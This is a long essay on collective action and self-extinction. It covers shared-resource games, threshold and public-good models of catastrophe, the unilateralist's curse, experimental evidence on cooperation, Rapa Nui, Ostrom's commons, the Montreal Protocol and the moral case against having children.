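Governments and companies often decide how much a whole population takes from a resource. *The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games* (Vahmian and Paarporn, 2026) models several populations that share one resource. One population has a responsible policy, which would sustain the resource if that population were its only user. In the others, which Vahmian and Paarporn call greedy, individuals always get a higher payoff from heavy consumption, and each population's leader decides only how heavy it is. A leader's payoff is the population's rate of extraction times the long-run level of the resource, which runs from 0 (depleted) to 1 (abundant).

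The responsible population can restore the resource at a rate of at most θ. If the greedy populations together extract more than θ, the resource can fall to zero and stay there, and the model gives every leader a payoff of zero.

Exhausting the resource can be a Nash equilibrium. Suppose that θ is 1 and that three leaders each extract 0.6. If one stopped, the other two would still extract 1.2 and the resource would be lost, so none of the three can gain by changing course alone. With only two such leaders, either could save the resource by cutting back to 0.4 or less, and would profit from doing so if the responsible population's policy is strong enough. The equilibrium with three is fragile in that a leader who stops loses nothing, and if two of them stopped, the resource could recover.

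Vahmian and Paarporn then restrict the leaders to choices that don't destroy the resource outright, and ask what happens as the number of greedy populations grows. The outcome depends on the responsible population's policy. Let d be the extra payoff that one of its members gets for consuming little rather than much when the resource is depleted and the other members consume little. In the numerical examples, the resource level stays at about 0.28 when d is 0.8, falls to about 0.09 when d is 0.2, and declines towards zero when d is −1.

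The positive results are only partly reassuring. When d is positive and there are many leaders, their total extraction equals exactly θ, and any more would make the resource collapse. Even at θ, the model allows a range of stable resource levels down to zero, and Vahmian and Paarporn assume the highest. A small error by one leader or a bad year for regrowth could destroy a resource that survives at equilibrium. The leaders in the model also observe one another's extraction perfectly, which real governments can seldom do.

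### When the users die too

The number of users is fixed in all these models, so nobody dies when the resource runs out. In practice, people usually turn to something else. When whales become scarce, whalers can find other work. A species could drive itself extinct in this way only if all its members depended on the same resource and had no substitute.

Users who depend entirely on one resource become fewer as it declines, which may reduce the pressure on it soon enough for it to recover. In the example of a stock that grows by 50% a season, twenty users drive it down, but it starts to recover if hunger reduces them to nine. Users with another source of food don't become fewer, so they can exhaust the resource, but they survive its loss. As with Parvinen and Dieckmann's consumers, the users and the resource both disappear only if the users have no other food and the resource passes the point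 of no return before their numbers fall far enough.

Hardin's essay was mainly about population growth, which can push a resource towards that point. *Harvesting the Commons* (2019), by Partha Dasgupta, Mitra and Sorger, analyses a shared resource together with a growing human population. To illustrate the connection with the fish war, suppose that users need a catch of 0.0076 each per season to replace themselves, that their numbers rise when they catch more and fall when they catch less, and that they always harvest by the formula. The population grows until there are ten users, and the stock is then 0.083. Everyone lives at subsistence, but neither the users nor the fish die out.

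A minimum viable stock changes this. If the fish cannot recover when a harvest leaves less than 1% of the unfished stock, eight users leave just enough fish and nine leave too few. Each user would still be catching more than enough to live on when their number passed eight, so they would not go hungry in time to notice the danger.

Rational users who knew about the limit would have a strong reason to stop short of it. Under logarithmic utility, a catch of zero is infinitely bad, so any user who could save the stock single-handedly would do so whatever the sacrifice. But real people accept some risk of death for limited gains, and they may die of other causes before the stock runs out. The twenty users who exhaust a million fish in 44 seasons give the last season only about a tenth of the weight they give the present. If they discount the future because they may not live to see it, the people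 who starve will mostly be their descendants.

Even users who expect to live to see the resource run out may not prevent it. Each would prefer that someone else cut their catch, and a user who expects the others to exceed the limit anyway has no reason to go hungry in the meantime.

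## Survival as a shared good: why agents who would die too may still not act

An obvious objection to the idea of rational self-extinction is that the agents would be destroying themselves. A fisher who helps ruin a fish stock can hope to be dead or in another trade before it runs out, but someone who helps cause a catastrophe that kills everyone dies in it. If every agent wants to live, it seems that each will do its part to prevent the catastrophe.

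Agents may not act to prevent a catastrophe that would kill them too, because even an agent that values its survival highly may gain little from its own contribution. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 agents face a catastrophe that would kill them all and has a 20% chance of happening if nobody acts. Each agent values its own survival at 500 units and can give up 1 unit to cut that chance by 0.1 percentage points. An agent that contributes gains 0.001 × 500 = 0.5 units and gives up 1, so it loses 0.5 whatever the others do, and all 200 decline. If all of them had contributed, they would have removed the danger, and each would have gained 100 units for the 1 it gave up.

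Economists call this kind of protection a public good because nobody can be excluded from it and one agent's safety doesn't reduce anyone else's, whereas a fish that one boat catches is lost to the other boats. Each payment produces benefits worth 100 in total, but the payer receives a benefit worth only 0.5. The species would probably survive a single 20% risk of extinction, but if every generation faced the same choice and made it the same way, the chance of surviving 20 generations would be about 1%.

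The agents would pay if they valued survival at more than 1,000, and so also if they valued it infinitely. Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, draws a similar conclusion from the economist Martin Weitzman's work on extreme climate risks. If there is no limit to how bad losses can be, each country should do all it can to reduce the risk, even if no other country helps. But real people don't value survival that highly.

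A little concern for others would also be enough. If each agent valued every other agent's survival at 1% of its own, a payment would be worth about 1.5 to the payer, and everyone would pay. Paying breaks even when that value is about 0.5%. In a larger population where each payment did proportionally less, the break-even value would be higher, but never above 1%. However, agents would have to care about every member of the population. Selection can't be expected to produce even this much concern, for the same reason that it eliminates the Frodo gene.

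### When one agent can tip the balance

The objection succeeds when a single agent's choice can decide whether the others live. Suppose the chance of catastrophe stays at 20% unless at least 150 of the 200 agents contribute, and falls to zero if they do. If 149 others are contributing, one more agent can gain 100 by contributing 1. It is therefore a Nash equilibrium for exactly 150 agents to contribute, because none of them can stop without bringing back the danger and the other 50 have no reason to join. But it is also an equilibrium for nobody to contribute, because a lone contribution achieves nothing.

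In a threshold game like this, where disaster strikes if joint effort falls short of a set level, the difficulty is mostly trust, because small doubts about each of the others are enough to prevent everyone from acting. If all 200 agents have to pay, paying is worthwhile for each one only if the chance that the other 199 will pay is above 1%. That chance is 1.8% if each of them independently pays with a probability of 98%. If the probability is 97%, the chance falls to 0.2%, and a rational agent keeps its money.

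Barrett argues that a treaty can remove these doubts. His argument uses a game that Manfred Milinski and colleagues designed for an experiment. Six players have 40 euros each and must contribute a total of 120. If they fall short, each has a 90% chance of losing whatever they have left. Everyone keeps 20 euros if they all give 20, but if nobody gives anything, each keeps an average of 4.

Suppose all six sign a treaty to give 20 each, and one withdraws. The remaining five can commit to giving 84 in total, or 16.80 each. The player who left can then pay the missing 36 and keep 4, or pay nothing and expect to keep 4. Barrett assumes this player pays, and the five could make paying the better choice by adding a few cents. Withdrawing therefore reduces a player's payoff from 20 to 4, so nobody withdraws. This argument requires that the five can commit first. In the experiment, the players could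 not communicate, and half the groups missed the target.

### When nobody knows the threshold

The illustration at the start of this section can also be read as a threshold game in which the agents do not know the threshold. If the number of payers needed to remove the 20% risk is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 200, each payment has a 1 in 200 chance of being decisive, so it reduces the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Suppose instead that the agents know the number is between 191 and 200, and that all of them are paying. An agent who stopped would raise the risk by 2 percentage points, and so lose 10 to save 1. Universal payment remains an equilibrium as long as the range of possible thresholds covers fewer than 100 numbers.

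Barrett analyses this difference in a model of N countries that reduce their emissions. If country i makes a cut of qᵢ and the cuts add up to Q, its payoff is

bQ − cqᵢ²/2,

minus a loss of X if Q is below the threshold T. The first term is the benefit of slowing gradual climate change, which every country enjoys, and the second is the country's own cost. A country that ignored the catastrophe would cut b/c. When all countries know the threshold, avoiding the catastrophe is a Nash equilibrium if

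X ≥ (c/2) × (T/N − b/c)².

In Barrett's example, b and c are both 1, and 20 countries must together cut emissions by 600, or 30 each, to avoid a catastrophe. A country that cuts only 1 saves 449.5 in costs and gives up 29 in benefits from slower warming, so it will do its share only if the catastrophe would cost it at least 420.5. For the countries as a group, avoiding the catastrophe is worthwhile once the loss to each reaches 50. If the loss is between 50 and 420.5, they face a prisoner's dilemma, and Barrett finds that no treaty would get them to avoid the catastrophe.

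Barrett then lets the threshold fall anywhere within a range, with every value equally likely. If all countries cut enough to be completely safe, one that cuts slightly less adds only slightly to the risk.

| What countries know about the threshold | Loss X that makes complete safety worthwhile for the group | Loss X that stops any one country from cutting less |
|---|---|---|
| It is 600 | 50 | 421 |
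| It is between 590 and 610 | 55 | 590 |
| It is between 550 and 650 | 78 | 3,150 |

The last two figures in the right-hand column follow from the payoffs. For example, with a range of 590 to 610, each country cuts 30.5. Cutting one unit less saves about 29.5 and raises the chance of catastrophe by one twentieth, so X must be at least 20 × 29.5 = 590. Barrett's table gives 8,703 and 9,923 for these two cases, more than the payoffs require. Slight uncertainty is therefore much less damaging than Barrett's figures suggest, although wide uncertainty still does great harm. With a loss of 1,000, countries can sustain complete safety if the range is no wider than about 33. Barrett and Dannenberg later predicted a dividing line of this kind, and their experiments supported it.

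Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be makes no difference in the model if countries care only about the average loss. Barrett's example is the millennium bug, where everyone knew the date but not the damage. Barrett also jokingly suggests building a doomsday machine that would set off a catastrophe at a specified level of greenhouse gases, so that countries would know exactly where the threshold was.

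### Leaders and firms as the agents

Barrett treats each country as a single agent. Rosenberg (2024), in *Does Homo Sapiens Need a Recipe for Survival?*, argues that the real agents are the politicians and firms that shape a country's policy for their own benefit. Part of the evidence is that countries go to war, which well-informed rational states would avoid by bargaining. This is weak evidence, because a rational state may still go to war if it is badly informed.

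Even if Rosenberg is right, selfish leaders might act where selfish individuals would not. Suppose the 200 agents in the first illustration belong to ten countries of 20, and each country has a leader who can make everyone in it pay. Doing so cuts the risk by 2 percentage points, which is worth 10 to the leader, who pays only 1. The leader declines only if imposing the payment also does them more than 9 worth of harm, such as by losing them office or the support of an industry. Rosenberg expects such harms to be common in climate policy and puts more hope in an energy source so cheap that firms would adopt it for profit. In the illustration, any private benefit above 0.5 would make paying worthwhile for an individual agent.

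### Agents that copy success

Threshold games can turn out differently when agents copy whoever is doing well instead of working out the best action. Santos and Pacheco (2011), in *Risk of collective failure provides an escape from the tragedy*, model a large population that forms random groups of N. At least M members of a group must contribute a share c of their money, or everyone in the group loses what they have left with probability r. If a share x of the population contributes, contributors do better than free-riders on average when

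r × P(x) > c,

where P(x) is the chance that exactly M − 1 of the other N − 1 members contribute, so that one more contribution decides the outcome.

With groups of six, three contributors needed and c = 0.1, the chance of being decisive is 10x²(1 − x)³, which is at most 35%. Contributors therefore die out if the risk r is below about 29%. At a risk of 50%, they spread if they start above 20% of the population, and settle at 63%. If failure is certain to bring disaster, they need to start above only 12%, and settle at 74%. High risk favours cooperation, but large groups make it harder. In groups of 48 with 24 contributors needed, the chance of being decisive is at most about 12%. Santos and Pacheco conclude that many small agreements may work better than one world summit.

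Their result is less encouraging for a catastrophe that would strike the whole species. Contributors can spread in the model because their groups succeed more often than the groups free-riders are in. If the whole population is one group, everyone succeeds or fails together, and free-riders always end up with more than contributors. Copying then spreads free-riding even when one more defection would be fatal, so selection can destroy the population. Rational agents could stop before that defection and save it, because each would compare what happens if it contributes with what happens if it doesn't, rather than comparing itself with its neighbours.

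The model also lets the population continue after groups fail. Even when the share of contributors has settled at 74%, about 4.5% of groups fall short in each round. A species could not learn over repeated rounds like this, because falling short once would make it extinct.

The risk itself can depend on how many agents cooperate. *Coevolutionary dynamics of cooperation, risk, and cost in collective risk games* (2026) models cooperation, its cost and the risk of failure as all affecting one another. Depending on where it starts, the population can sustain cooperation at low risk and little cost, or end up with universal free-riding and the highest possible risk.

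### Self-defeating theories

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) calls a theory directly collectively self-defeating if it is certain that, when everyone successfully follows it, they achieve the aims it gives them less well than if nobody had. One of his main examples is the self-interest theory, which says that each person has most reason to do whatever would be best for themselves. The 200 agents in the first illustration follow this theory perfectly, and all are worse off than if none had.

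This doesn't show that the agents were irrational. The self-interest theory is about what one person has reason to do, and each agent did better by not contributing. Parfit therefore does not think collective self-defeat refutes the theory. But it does show that a group can reach a bad outcome without any of its members making a mistake. The threshold game differs because agents who all follow self-interest might reach the safe equilibrium, so the theory isn't certain to defeat itself there.

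Parfit holds moral theories to a higher standard, arguing that no plausible one can be directly collectively self-defeating. Ordinary morality may fail this test because it tells people to put their own families first. If the 200 agents were parents who each cared only about their own child's survival, and valued it at 500, the calculation would be the same and all the children would be in danger. Budolfson (2024), in *Why Morality and Other Forms of Normativity*, rejects Parfit's test, arguing that morality and every other interesting kind of normative theory are sometimes collectively self-defeating. If that is right, collective self-defeat is not an objection to self-interest in particular.

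Self-interest can also give people a reason to become less self-interested. Someone who reliably keeps promises can make agreements that others would refuse an opportunist. If the 200 agents could make themselves trustworthy and recognise that trait in one another, each could promise to pay on condition that all the others did. If they were copies of one another, they might not need to promise. Functional agents would then compare everyone paying with nobody paying, and would choose to pay.

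### The unilateralist's curse

The agents so far have failed because each cares too little about the others. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe a danger that remains when everyone wants what is best for all. Suppose that any one of N agents can take some action that affects everybody, such as releasing a new organism. Each agent estimates the action's value and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the action is in fact harmful and each agent has a probability p of wrongly thinking it good, the chance that somebody takes it is

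1 − (1 − p)^N.

Whether anyone acts depends on the most optimistic agent's estimate, so the chance of action grows with the number of agents. If an action's true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, then p, the chance that any one agent acts, is about 16%. The chance that at least one acts is about 50% with four agents and 97% with 20. If the true value is −3, p is only 0.13%, but the chance that at least one of 1,000 agents acts is still 74%.

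The same problem can block protective measures. If a useful treaty needs the consent of 20 countries and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it harmful, it fails 64% of the time.

Agents who understand the problem can reduce it by considering what it would mean if their own choice were decisive. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* works through a case in which an action is equally likely to be good or bad and each agent's impression is right 75% of the time. If 15 agents follow their impressions, at least one almost always acts when the action is bad. But an agent's choice matters only if the other 14 hold back, and if they do so because they think the action is bad, they are probably right. If everyone always held back, however, an agent could infer nothing from the others' restraint and should act on a good impression after all. In equilibrium, an agent with a good impression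 acts about 15% of the time. Someone then takes a bad action 43% of the time, and no one takes a good one 18% of the time. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

These figures assume that a harmful action is about as bad as a beneficial one is good. If the action might kill everyone, rational agents would want to be nearly certain before taking it, and in this example none of them would act on an impression that is only 75% reliable. The curse is therefore most likely to lead to extinction when agents don't realise how much is at stake or think that doing nothing is even more dangerous. Thomas Austin, who released rabbits in Australia in 1859, reportedly thought a few would be harmless.

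Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which agents make themselves less likely to act alone, for instance by deferring to a vote. They acknowledge that dissenters have often done good. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret documents about the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have objected. Conformity is easier to defend when a mistake could kill everyone, because people who hold off on a beneficial step can usually take it later.

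### The Paradox of Doom

*The Paradox of Doom* gives another reason why agents may neglect their own protection, which is that the risk of extinction makes them impatient. In its model, humanity has a constant probability M of going extinct each year, and each person also has a probability m of dying from other causes. A selfish person gives a benefit t years away a weight of

(1 − M)^t × (1 − m)^t,

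which is the chance of living to enjoy it. Someone who cares equally about all future members of a family of constant size gives it a weight of (1 − M)^t, since births make up for ordinary deaths.

Suppose m is 2%. If M rises from 0.1% to 2%, the weight a selfish person gives to a benefit 50 years away falls from 35% to 13%. For the person who cares about the family, it falls from 95% to 36%. Projects with distant benefits become less attractive to both. The paper concludes that people who come to believe in a high risk of extinction will invest less in preventing it, which makes extinction more likely.

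The model doesn't include a choice about prevention, however, so this conclusion needs a further step. Prevention changes the risk itself, and its value depends on how long the danger lasts. If each year of the family's existence is worth 1 and people discount the future only because of the extinction risk, the family's expected future is worth 1/M, which is 1,000 when the yearly risk M is 0.1% and 50 when it is 2%. Permanently cutting the yearly risk by 0.01 percentage points is then worth 111 in the first case and only 0.25 in the second. The paradox therefore holds for small permanent improvements, and the effect is very large.

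The paradox disappears if people can remove all of one year's risk. Doing so is worth exactly 1 whether the constant yearly risk is high or low, because at higher risk the greater chance of preventing a disaster offsets the lower value of the future. The paradox reverses if the danger is temporary. If the risk is 2% this year and 0.1% in every later year, removing this year's risk is worth 0.02 × 1,000 = 20. People who believed they were living through an unusually dangerous period would then have more reason to act.

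People also discount the future for other reasons. If they discount it by a further 5% a year, the value of the small permanent cut falls by about 45% between the low-risk and high-risk cases, instead of by more than 99%. The paper makes an exception for measures that people expect to work, because people would then lower their estimate of the risk and become more patient.

Unlike free-riding, this impatience could affect even a single planner who decided for everyone. In the first illustration, suppose the 200 agents believe that a later disaster will probably kill them anyway, and so value surviving this one at 250 instead of 500. Each agent who pays 1 then gets back 0.25 from that payment instead of 0.5. But if a binding agreement made all of them pay, each would still get back 50, and the agreement would be worthwhile as long as they valued their survival at more than 5.

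## What people do in these games, in experiments and in practice

Real people are often less selfish than the agents in these models, and they reason less reliably. Economists and psychologists have had volunteers play such games for small sums of money, usually in groups of two to ten. Many players give up money to protect strangers, yet groups still often destroy what they share or fail to prevent an avoidable loss.

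### Destroying a shared resource

In *Probabilistic Destruction of Common-Pool Resources*, Walker and Gardner (1992) let volunteers draw on a shared resource that was more likely to be permanently destroyed the more the group took. In one version, even players following the equilibrium strategy would have run a significant risk of destroying it. Every group destroyed the resource, most of them quickly. Another version added a risk-free equilibrium that paid nearly as much as the best possible outcome, but the groups did not settle on it.

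Restraint is also harder to sustain when players can seize the resource. In the fish war, the threat of future overfishing can deter cheats, but only if they expect to go on sharing the stock. De Luca, Sekeris and Spengler (2018), in *Can Violence Harm Cooperation?*, paired 116 students who drew points from a regrowing pool. In each round a student could take a little, take a lot, or force an equal split that destroyed part of the pool. For half the students, the split destroyed 60% of the pool and was never worthwhile. For the others, it destroyed less when the pool was small. This second group cooperated less than the first even in the early rounds, when a split was still unlikely. Players who expect a split later have less to fear from punishment, so they have less reason to hold back now.

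### Paying to prevent a shared loss

Barrett's treaty argument uses a game from an experiment that Manfred Milinski and colleagues published in 2008. Thirty groups of six students each had ten rounds to contribute a total of 120 euros per group. Each student started with 40 euros, and if the group fell short, its members risked losing whatever they had left. Five of ten groups reached the target when that risk was 90%, one of ten when it was 50%, and none of ten when it was 10%.

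Failing at 10% made sense, because players who gave nothing kept 36 euros on average, compared with 20 if everyone paid a fair share. At 50%, both averaged 20 euros. Giving nothing was clearly worse only at 90%, where half the groups still failed.

*Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (2018) repeated the game at the 90% risk with unequal starting sums, between 20 and 60 euros, and found that poorer players gave a larger share of their money than richer ones.

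Uncertainty about the threshold harms cooperation more. In a 2012 experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg found that groups usually avoided the loss when they knew the threshold, even if they didn't know how large the loss would be. When they didn't know the threshold, cooperation collapsed. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes a 2014 follow-up that tested narrower ranges for the threshold. Groups of ten bought poker chips, and each player lost 15 euros if the group bought too few. A player could buy up to ten chips at 0.10 euros each and up to ten more at 1 euro each, and every chip paid 0.05 euros to each member of the group.

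The middle column below, calculated from these payoffs, gives a player's expected benefit from buying one more chip when the group's total is already within the range of possible thresholds.

| Chips needed | Benefit of one more chip to its buyer | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 15.05 euros if it is the 150th | 8 of 10 |
| Between 145 and 155 | 1.55 euros | 4 of 10 |
| Between 140 and 160 | 0.80 euros | 0 of 10 |
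| Between 135 and 165 | 0.55 euros | 0 of 10 |
| Between 100 and 200 | 0.20 euros | 0 of 10 |

A group had to buy some of the expensive chips to be safe. Buying them was in a player's own interest only in the top two rows, and those were the only conditions in which any group succeeded.

Hurlstone and colleagues then tested whether a warning halfway through the game would help groups avoid a loss. They put 240 people into groups of six and gave each person 40 dollars. Players could make nonbinding proposals and pledges. A group that gave less than a threshold amount lost 90% of its remaining money. When the threshold was 120 dollars, nine of ten groups reached it. When it could be anything from 0 to 240, only three of ten gave at least 120. Some groups learned after five rounds that it lay between 108 and 132, and seven of ten then gave at least 120. With so few groups, the improvement from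 three to seven could be chance. Only two of these groups gave the 132 dollars that would have guaranteed their safety, although this was just 22 dollars each.

Groups in the uncertain condition gave 101 dollars on average, far more than the equilibrium of about 11 dollars for selfish players. They still faced a 58% chance of catastrophe.

Uncertainty doesn't always reduce contributions. Luistro Jonsson and Jonsson (2025), in *Cooperation in the face of disaster*, had 884 people in Sweden and the Philippines play 20 rounds in groups of four. Each player received 20 units a round and could put some into a common pot, which grew by 60% and was shared equally at the end. In most treatments, each round had a 10% or 40% chance of a check, and if a check came, a group that had given less than 60 units that round lost everything it had earned so far. Players facing this risk gave 27% more than those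 facing none. When the threshold could be anything from 50 to 70, contributions rose towards 70.

The payoffs explain why uncertainty had the opposite effect here. Each unit put into the pot returned 0.4 to the giver, so it cost 0.6. With a 40% chance of a check and 21 possible thresholds, each unit also reduced the chance of losing everything by about 1.9 percentage points. Giving was therefore worthwhile for anyone with more than about 32 units to lose, which most players would have had after two rounds.

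Even so, groups failed 42% of the checks. They went on playing after a disaster, so they could learn from it. Contributions did not rise in the first round after a failure, perhaps because players thought another check was unlikely so soon, but they rose sharply in the second.

Fear of a larger loss can also reduce cooperation. Walker, Blanco and Haller, in *Externalities in appropriation*, found that people who expected little cooperation from their group cooperated even less as the possible loss grew. This can be rational in a threshold game, since a contribution is wasted if the others don't contribute enough.

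People also misjudge what a single contribution achieves. *Misjudgment Exacerbates Collective Action Problems* (Lewis, Srna and colleagues, 2024) reports nine experiments in which people often thought collective action was worthwhile but individual action was not, even when the ratio of costs to benefits was the same. The bias appeared in adults and children, and affected elected policymakers' views on policy and judges' reading of a climate lawsuit.

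This makes it less likely that a little concern for others would be enough. In the earlier illustration with 200 agents, each payment cut the risk by only 0.1 percentage points. Someone who treats that reduction as zero will not pay, however much they care about the other 199 agents.

### Resources that later players need

In *Cooperating with the future* (2014), Hauser, Rand and colleagues tested whether people would leave something for strangers who could never repay them. Five players, called a generation, shared a pool of 100 units, and each could take up to 20. If they took no more than 50 in total, the pool refilled for the next five players. Otherwise, all later generations got nothing. After each generation there was an 80% chance of another.

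Most players (68%) were considerate, taking 10 units or fewer. Yet of the 18 pools that continued to a second generation, only four had been refilled, and none reached the fourth generation intact. This is mostly because one greedy player is enough to ruin the pool if the other four each take exactly 10, and the chance that all five players are considerate is 0.68⁵, or about 15%.

Hauser and colleagues then let each generation vote. Every player proposed an amount, and all five received the median proposal. All 20 pools in this treatment survived in every generation. With voting, three considerate players out of five are enough. If 68% of people were considerate, a group would have at least three 81% of the time. The share of considerate players also rose to 88%, which raises that chance to almost 99% per generation. The share probably rose because players no longer feared being taken advantage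 of.

Voting failed when it didn't bind everyone. In another treatment, three of the five players voted and were bound by the result, while the other two took what they liked. In simulations based on the players' choices, 1.5% of pools lasted 15 generations under this rule, compared with 84% when the vote bound all five. Voting also can't help if most voters are selfish, since the current generation would earn most by emptying the pool.

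*Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous* (Balmford, Marino and Hauser, 2023) repeated the experiment online with 415 people and a stricter limit of 40 units. Without voting, 17% of generations refilled the pool when they knew the limit, and 23% did when they knew only that it was between 30 and 50. With voting, the figures were 88% and 85%. Even at 88% a generation, a pool would have only about a 7% chance of lasting 20 generations, because a single failure is permanent.

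### Small stakes and surviving players

Players in these experiments stood to lose between one dollar and a few dozen dollars. Balmford and colleagues cite evidence that the size of the stakes has little effect on behaviour in such games. But that evidence comes from comparing sums of money, and no experiment can put players' lives at risk.

When the possible loss is limited, it can be rational to accept a risk of disaster. In the game with a threshold between 0 and 240 dollars, a group that wanted the highest average earnings would give about 107 dollars and accept a 56% chance of catastrophe. If failure cost each player a further 1,000 dollars, each dollar given would reduce a player's expected loss by more than 4 dollars, so even a selfish player would give. Groups this small would probably take fewer risks with their lives than with small sums of money.

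Players in a very large group have less reason to contribute. If eight billion people played the same game with 40 dollars each, and the threshold could be anything up to their combined 320 billion, a player who valued survival at 10 million dollars would get back about three thousandths of a cent for each dollar given. Laboratory players also see exactly what the others contribute, which billions of people cannot do. Governments that act for millions of citizens are more like the laboratory players, if their leaders want what their citizens want.

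The experiments are therefore better evidence about what makes cooperation fail than about how often it would fail if extinction were at stake. They show that a greedy minority can ruin a resource that most people try to protect, and that uncertainty about a threshold can undo an agreement. A failure rate of one half among students playing for 40 euros is very weak evidence about the probability that humanity would fail.

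### Rapa Nui

The story of Rapa Nui, or Easter Island, is the best-known account of a society destroying itself by overusing its resources. Polynesians reached the extremely isolated Pacific island by about 1250. In the version that Jared Diamond popularised in 2005, rival clans felled the trees to move ever larger statues. Without large trees, they couldn't build canoes for deep-sea fishing. Food ran short, war followed, and a population of perhaps 15,000 collapsed in the 1600s. European visitors in the 1700s estimated the population at 1,500 to 3,000.

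Genetic evidence now weighs heavily against the collapse. Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues (2024), in *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas*, sequenced the genomes of 15 islanders whose remains are in a Paris museum. A population crash leaves the survivors' descendants with less genetic diversity and a characteristic pattern of shared DNA, so the researchers simulated many population histories and compared the results with the islanders' genomes. Histories in which the population fell by half or more in the 1600s did not fit. The best fit was a small founding population that grew slowly until the 1860s.

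The test does not exclude a smaller decline, and Moreno-Mayar and colleagues stress that it provides no direct evidence about damage to the island's environment. In the *Peer Review File*, one referee pointed out that the finding rests on simulations rather than on remains from the period of the supposed collapse.

Most of the other evidence also counts against a population collapse on Rapa Nui. Davis, DiNapoli and colleagues (2024), in *Island-wide characterization of agricultural production challenges the demographic collapse hypothesis*, mapped the island's rock gardens and found too few to have fed the large population that the collapse hypothesis requires. *Approximate Bayesian Computation of radiocarbon and paleoenvironmental record shows population resilience* (2021) found no collapse before European contact in any of its fitted models, though it had few radiocarbon dates. But *Ecology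 of the collapse of Rapa Nui society* (2020) did find a collapse, which it attributed to an increasingly dry climate and falling productivity.

Outsiders brought the islanders much closer to extinction. In the 1860s, Peruvian slave raiders kidnapped a third of the population, and a smallpox outbreak then left about 110 people. Even in Diamond's version, some islanders survived the collapse, though they supposedly had no way to leave.

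### Commons that last

Many communities have managed shared resources for centuries. Baur and Nax (2021), in *Measures against the abandonment of common property summer pastures*, describe European pastures whose users prevented overgrazing by organising themselves. The threat to these pastures today is too little use.

Elinor Ostrom compared lasting commons with failed ones in her 1990 book *Governing the Commons*. In the lasting ones, it was clear who could use the resource and how much they could take. The rules suited local conditions, and users could help change them. The people who checked compliance were users themselves or answered to them, and penalties began small and grew with repeated offences. Disputes were easy to settle, governments respected the users' right to organise, and larger systems were built up from smaller ones. Ostrom used these features to explain why some institutions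 last, but didn't claim that they guarantee success. Her cases had between 50 and 15,000 users, most of whom depended heavily on the resource.

Bali's water associations, called subaks, show how circumstances can make sharing worthwhile. Upstream rice farmers can take water before it reaches their neighbours. But pests move between neighbouring fields that ripen at different times, so farmers want to plant and harvest together. They can do this only if everyone has enough water.

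Suppose each farmer's harvest is worth 10, and pests destroy 3 of it if upstream and downstream farmers plant at different times. If upstream farmers take all the water they want, downstream farmers who plant at the same time as them lose 4 to drought, so they prefer to plant later and lose 3 to pests. Everyone then gets 7. If upstream farmers give up water worth 1 to them, and this reduces the drought loss downstream to 2, downstream farmers plant at the same time and get 8. Upstream farmers get 9, so even a selfish upstream farmer is better off sharing.

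*Averting Evolutionary Suicide from the Tragedy of the Commons* (Lansing, Chung and colleagues, 2021) treats the ruin of an irrigation system by free-riders as a form of evolutionary suicide. Its survey of 20 subaks, or Balinese irrigation associations, found several distinct regimes, each with its own pattern of responses to environmental threats, so a rule that works in one subak may fail in another. The survey covered only surviving subaks, so it can reveal little about those that broke down. Farmers who lost their irrigation could also survive by moving or finding other work.

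### Cooperation at world scale

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 shows that nearly every government can cooperate to protect something the whole world shares. Countries agreed to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other gases that destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified it. Production of the controlled gases has fallen by about 99%, and the ozone layer over Antarctica is expected to recover by around 2066, according to a United Nations assessment in 2022.

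The incentives to phase down CFCs were unusually favourable. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that doing so would cost the United States about 21 billion dollars and bring it benefits worth about 1,373 billion, even if no other country took part. Most of the estimated benefit came from preventing deaths from skin cancer. In the illustration with 200 agents, each agent got back half of what it put in. By the agency's estimate, the United States would get back about 65 times what it spent. Manufacturers could also sell substitutes, and richer countries paid poorer ones to switch.

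Several of Ostrom's conditions can hold at this scale. Monitoring worked in 2018, when scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned gas. Researchers traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions soon fell. The Protocol also restricts trade in the controlled gases with countries outside it, which gave reluctant governments a reason to join. But nobody can exclude a country from the atmosphere, and no world government can force one to sign. The experiment in which two of five players could ignore the vote suggests how much damage a few outsiders could do where trade restrictions are too weak to make them join.

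Villages can learn from a neighbour whose pasture fails, but people have no other atmosphere to learn from. Governments still had a warning about the ozone layer because it thinned rather than disappearing all at once. Scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985, while the damage was limited and could still heal. A danger that kills everyone the first time it strikes may give no such warning.

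## Would rational agents stop having children?

Low birth rates could end a species without a catastrophe, after centuries of warning. In 1851 the philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer asked whether the human race would continue if people used reason alone, without desire or pleasure, to decide whether to have children. He suspected that anyone with enough sympathy for the next generation would spare it the burden of existence.

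Contraception has made the question less hypothetical. Selection gave people a strong desire for sex, which used to lead to children whether or not anyone wanted them. The number of children now depends much more on what people want. Rationality alone doesn't determine how many children someone wants, and a rational agent who loves children may want many. But there is a moral argument for having none and economic reasons for having few.

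### The moral case

The philosopher David Benatar makes a moral argument against having children in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006). He holds that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. Never existing therefore avoids all pain and deprives nobody of pleasure. Benatar concludes that coming into existence is always a harm, even if the life is happy and has only a pinprick of pain. He accepts that humanity should die out, preferably through a gradual decline that limits the suffering of the last generations.

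Critics of Benatar's asymmetry argue that if the absence of pain can be good even when nobody benefits from it, the absence of pleasure could be bad even when nobody is deprived of it. Benatar replies that people don't mourn the absence of happy lives on Mars, though they would be glad that nobody is suffering there.

Even a sound argument against having children would cause extinction only if almost everyone accepted it. If 99.9% of eight billion people did, the other eight million could still carry on the species, and they would raise the next generation.

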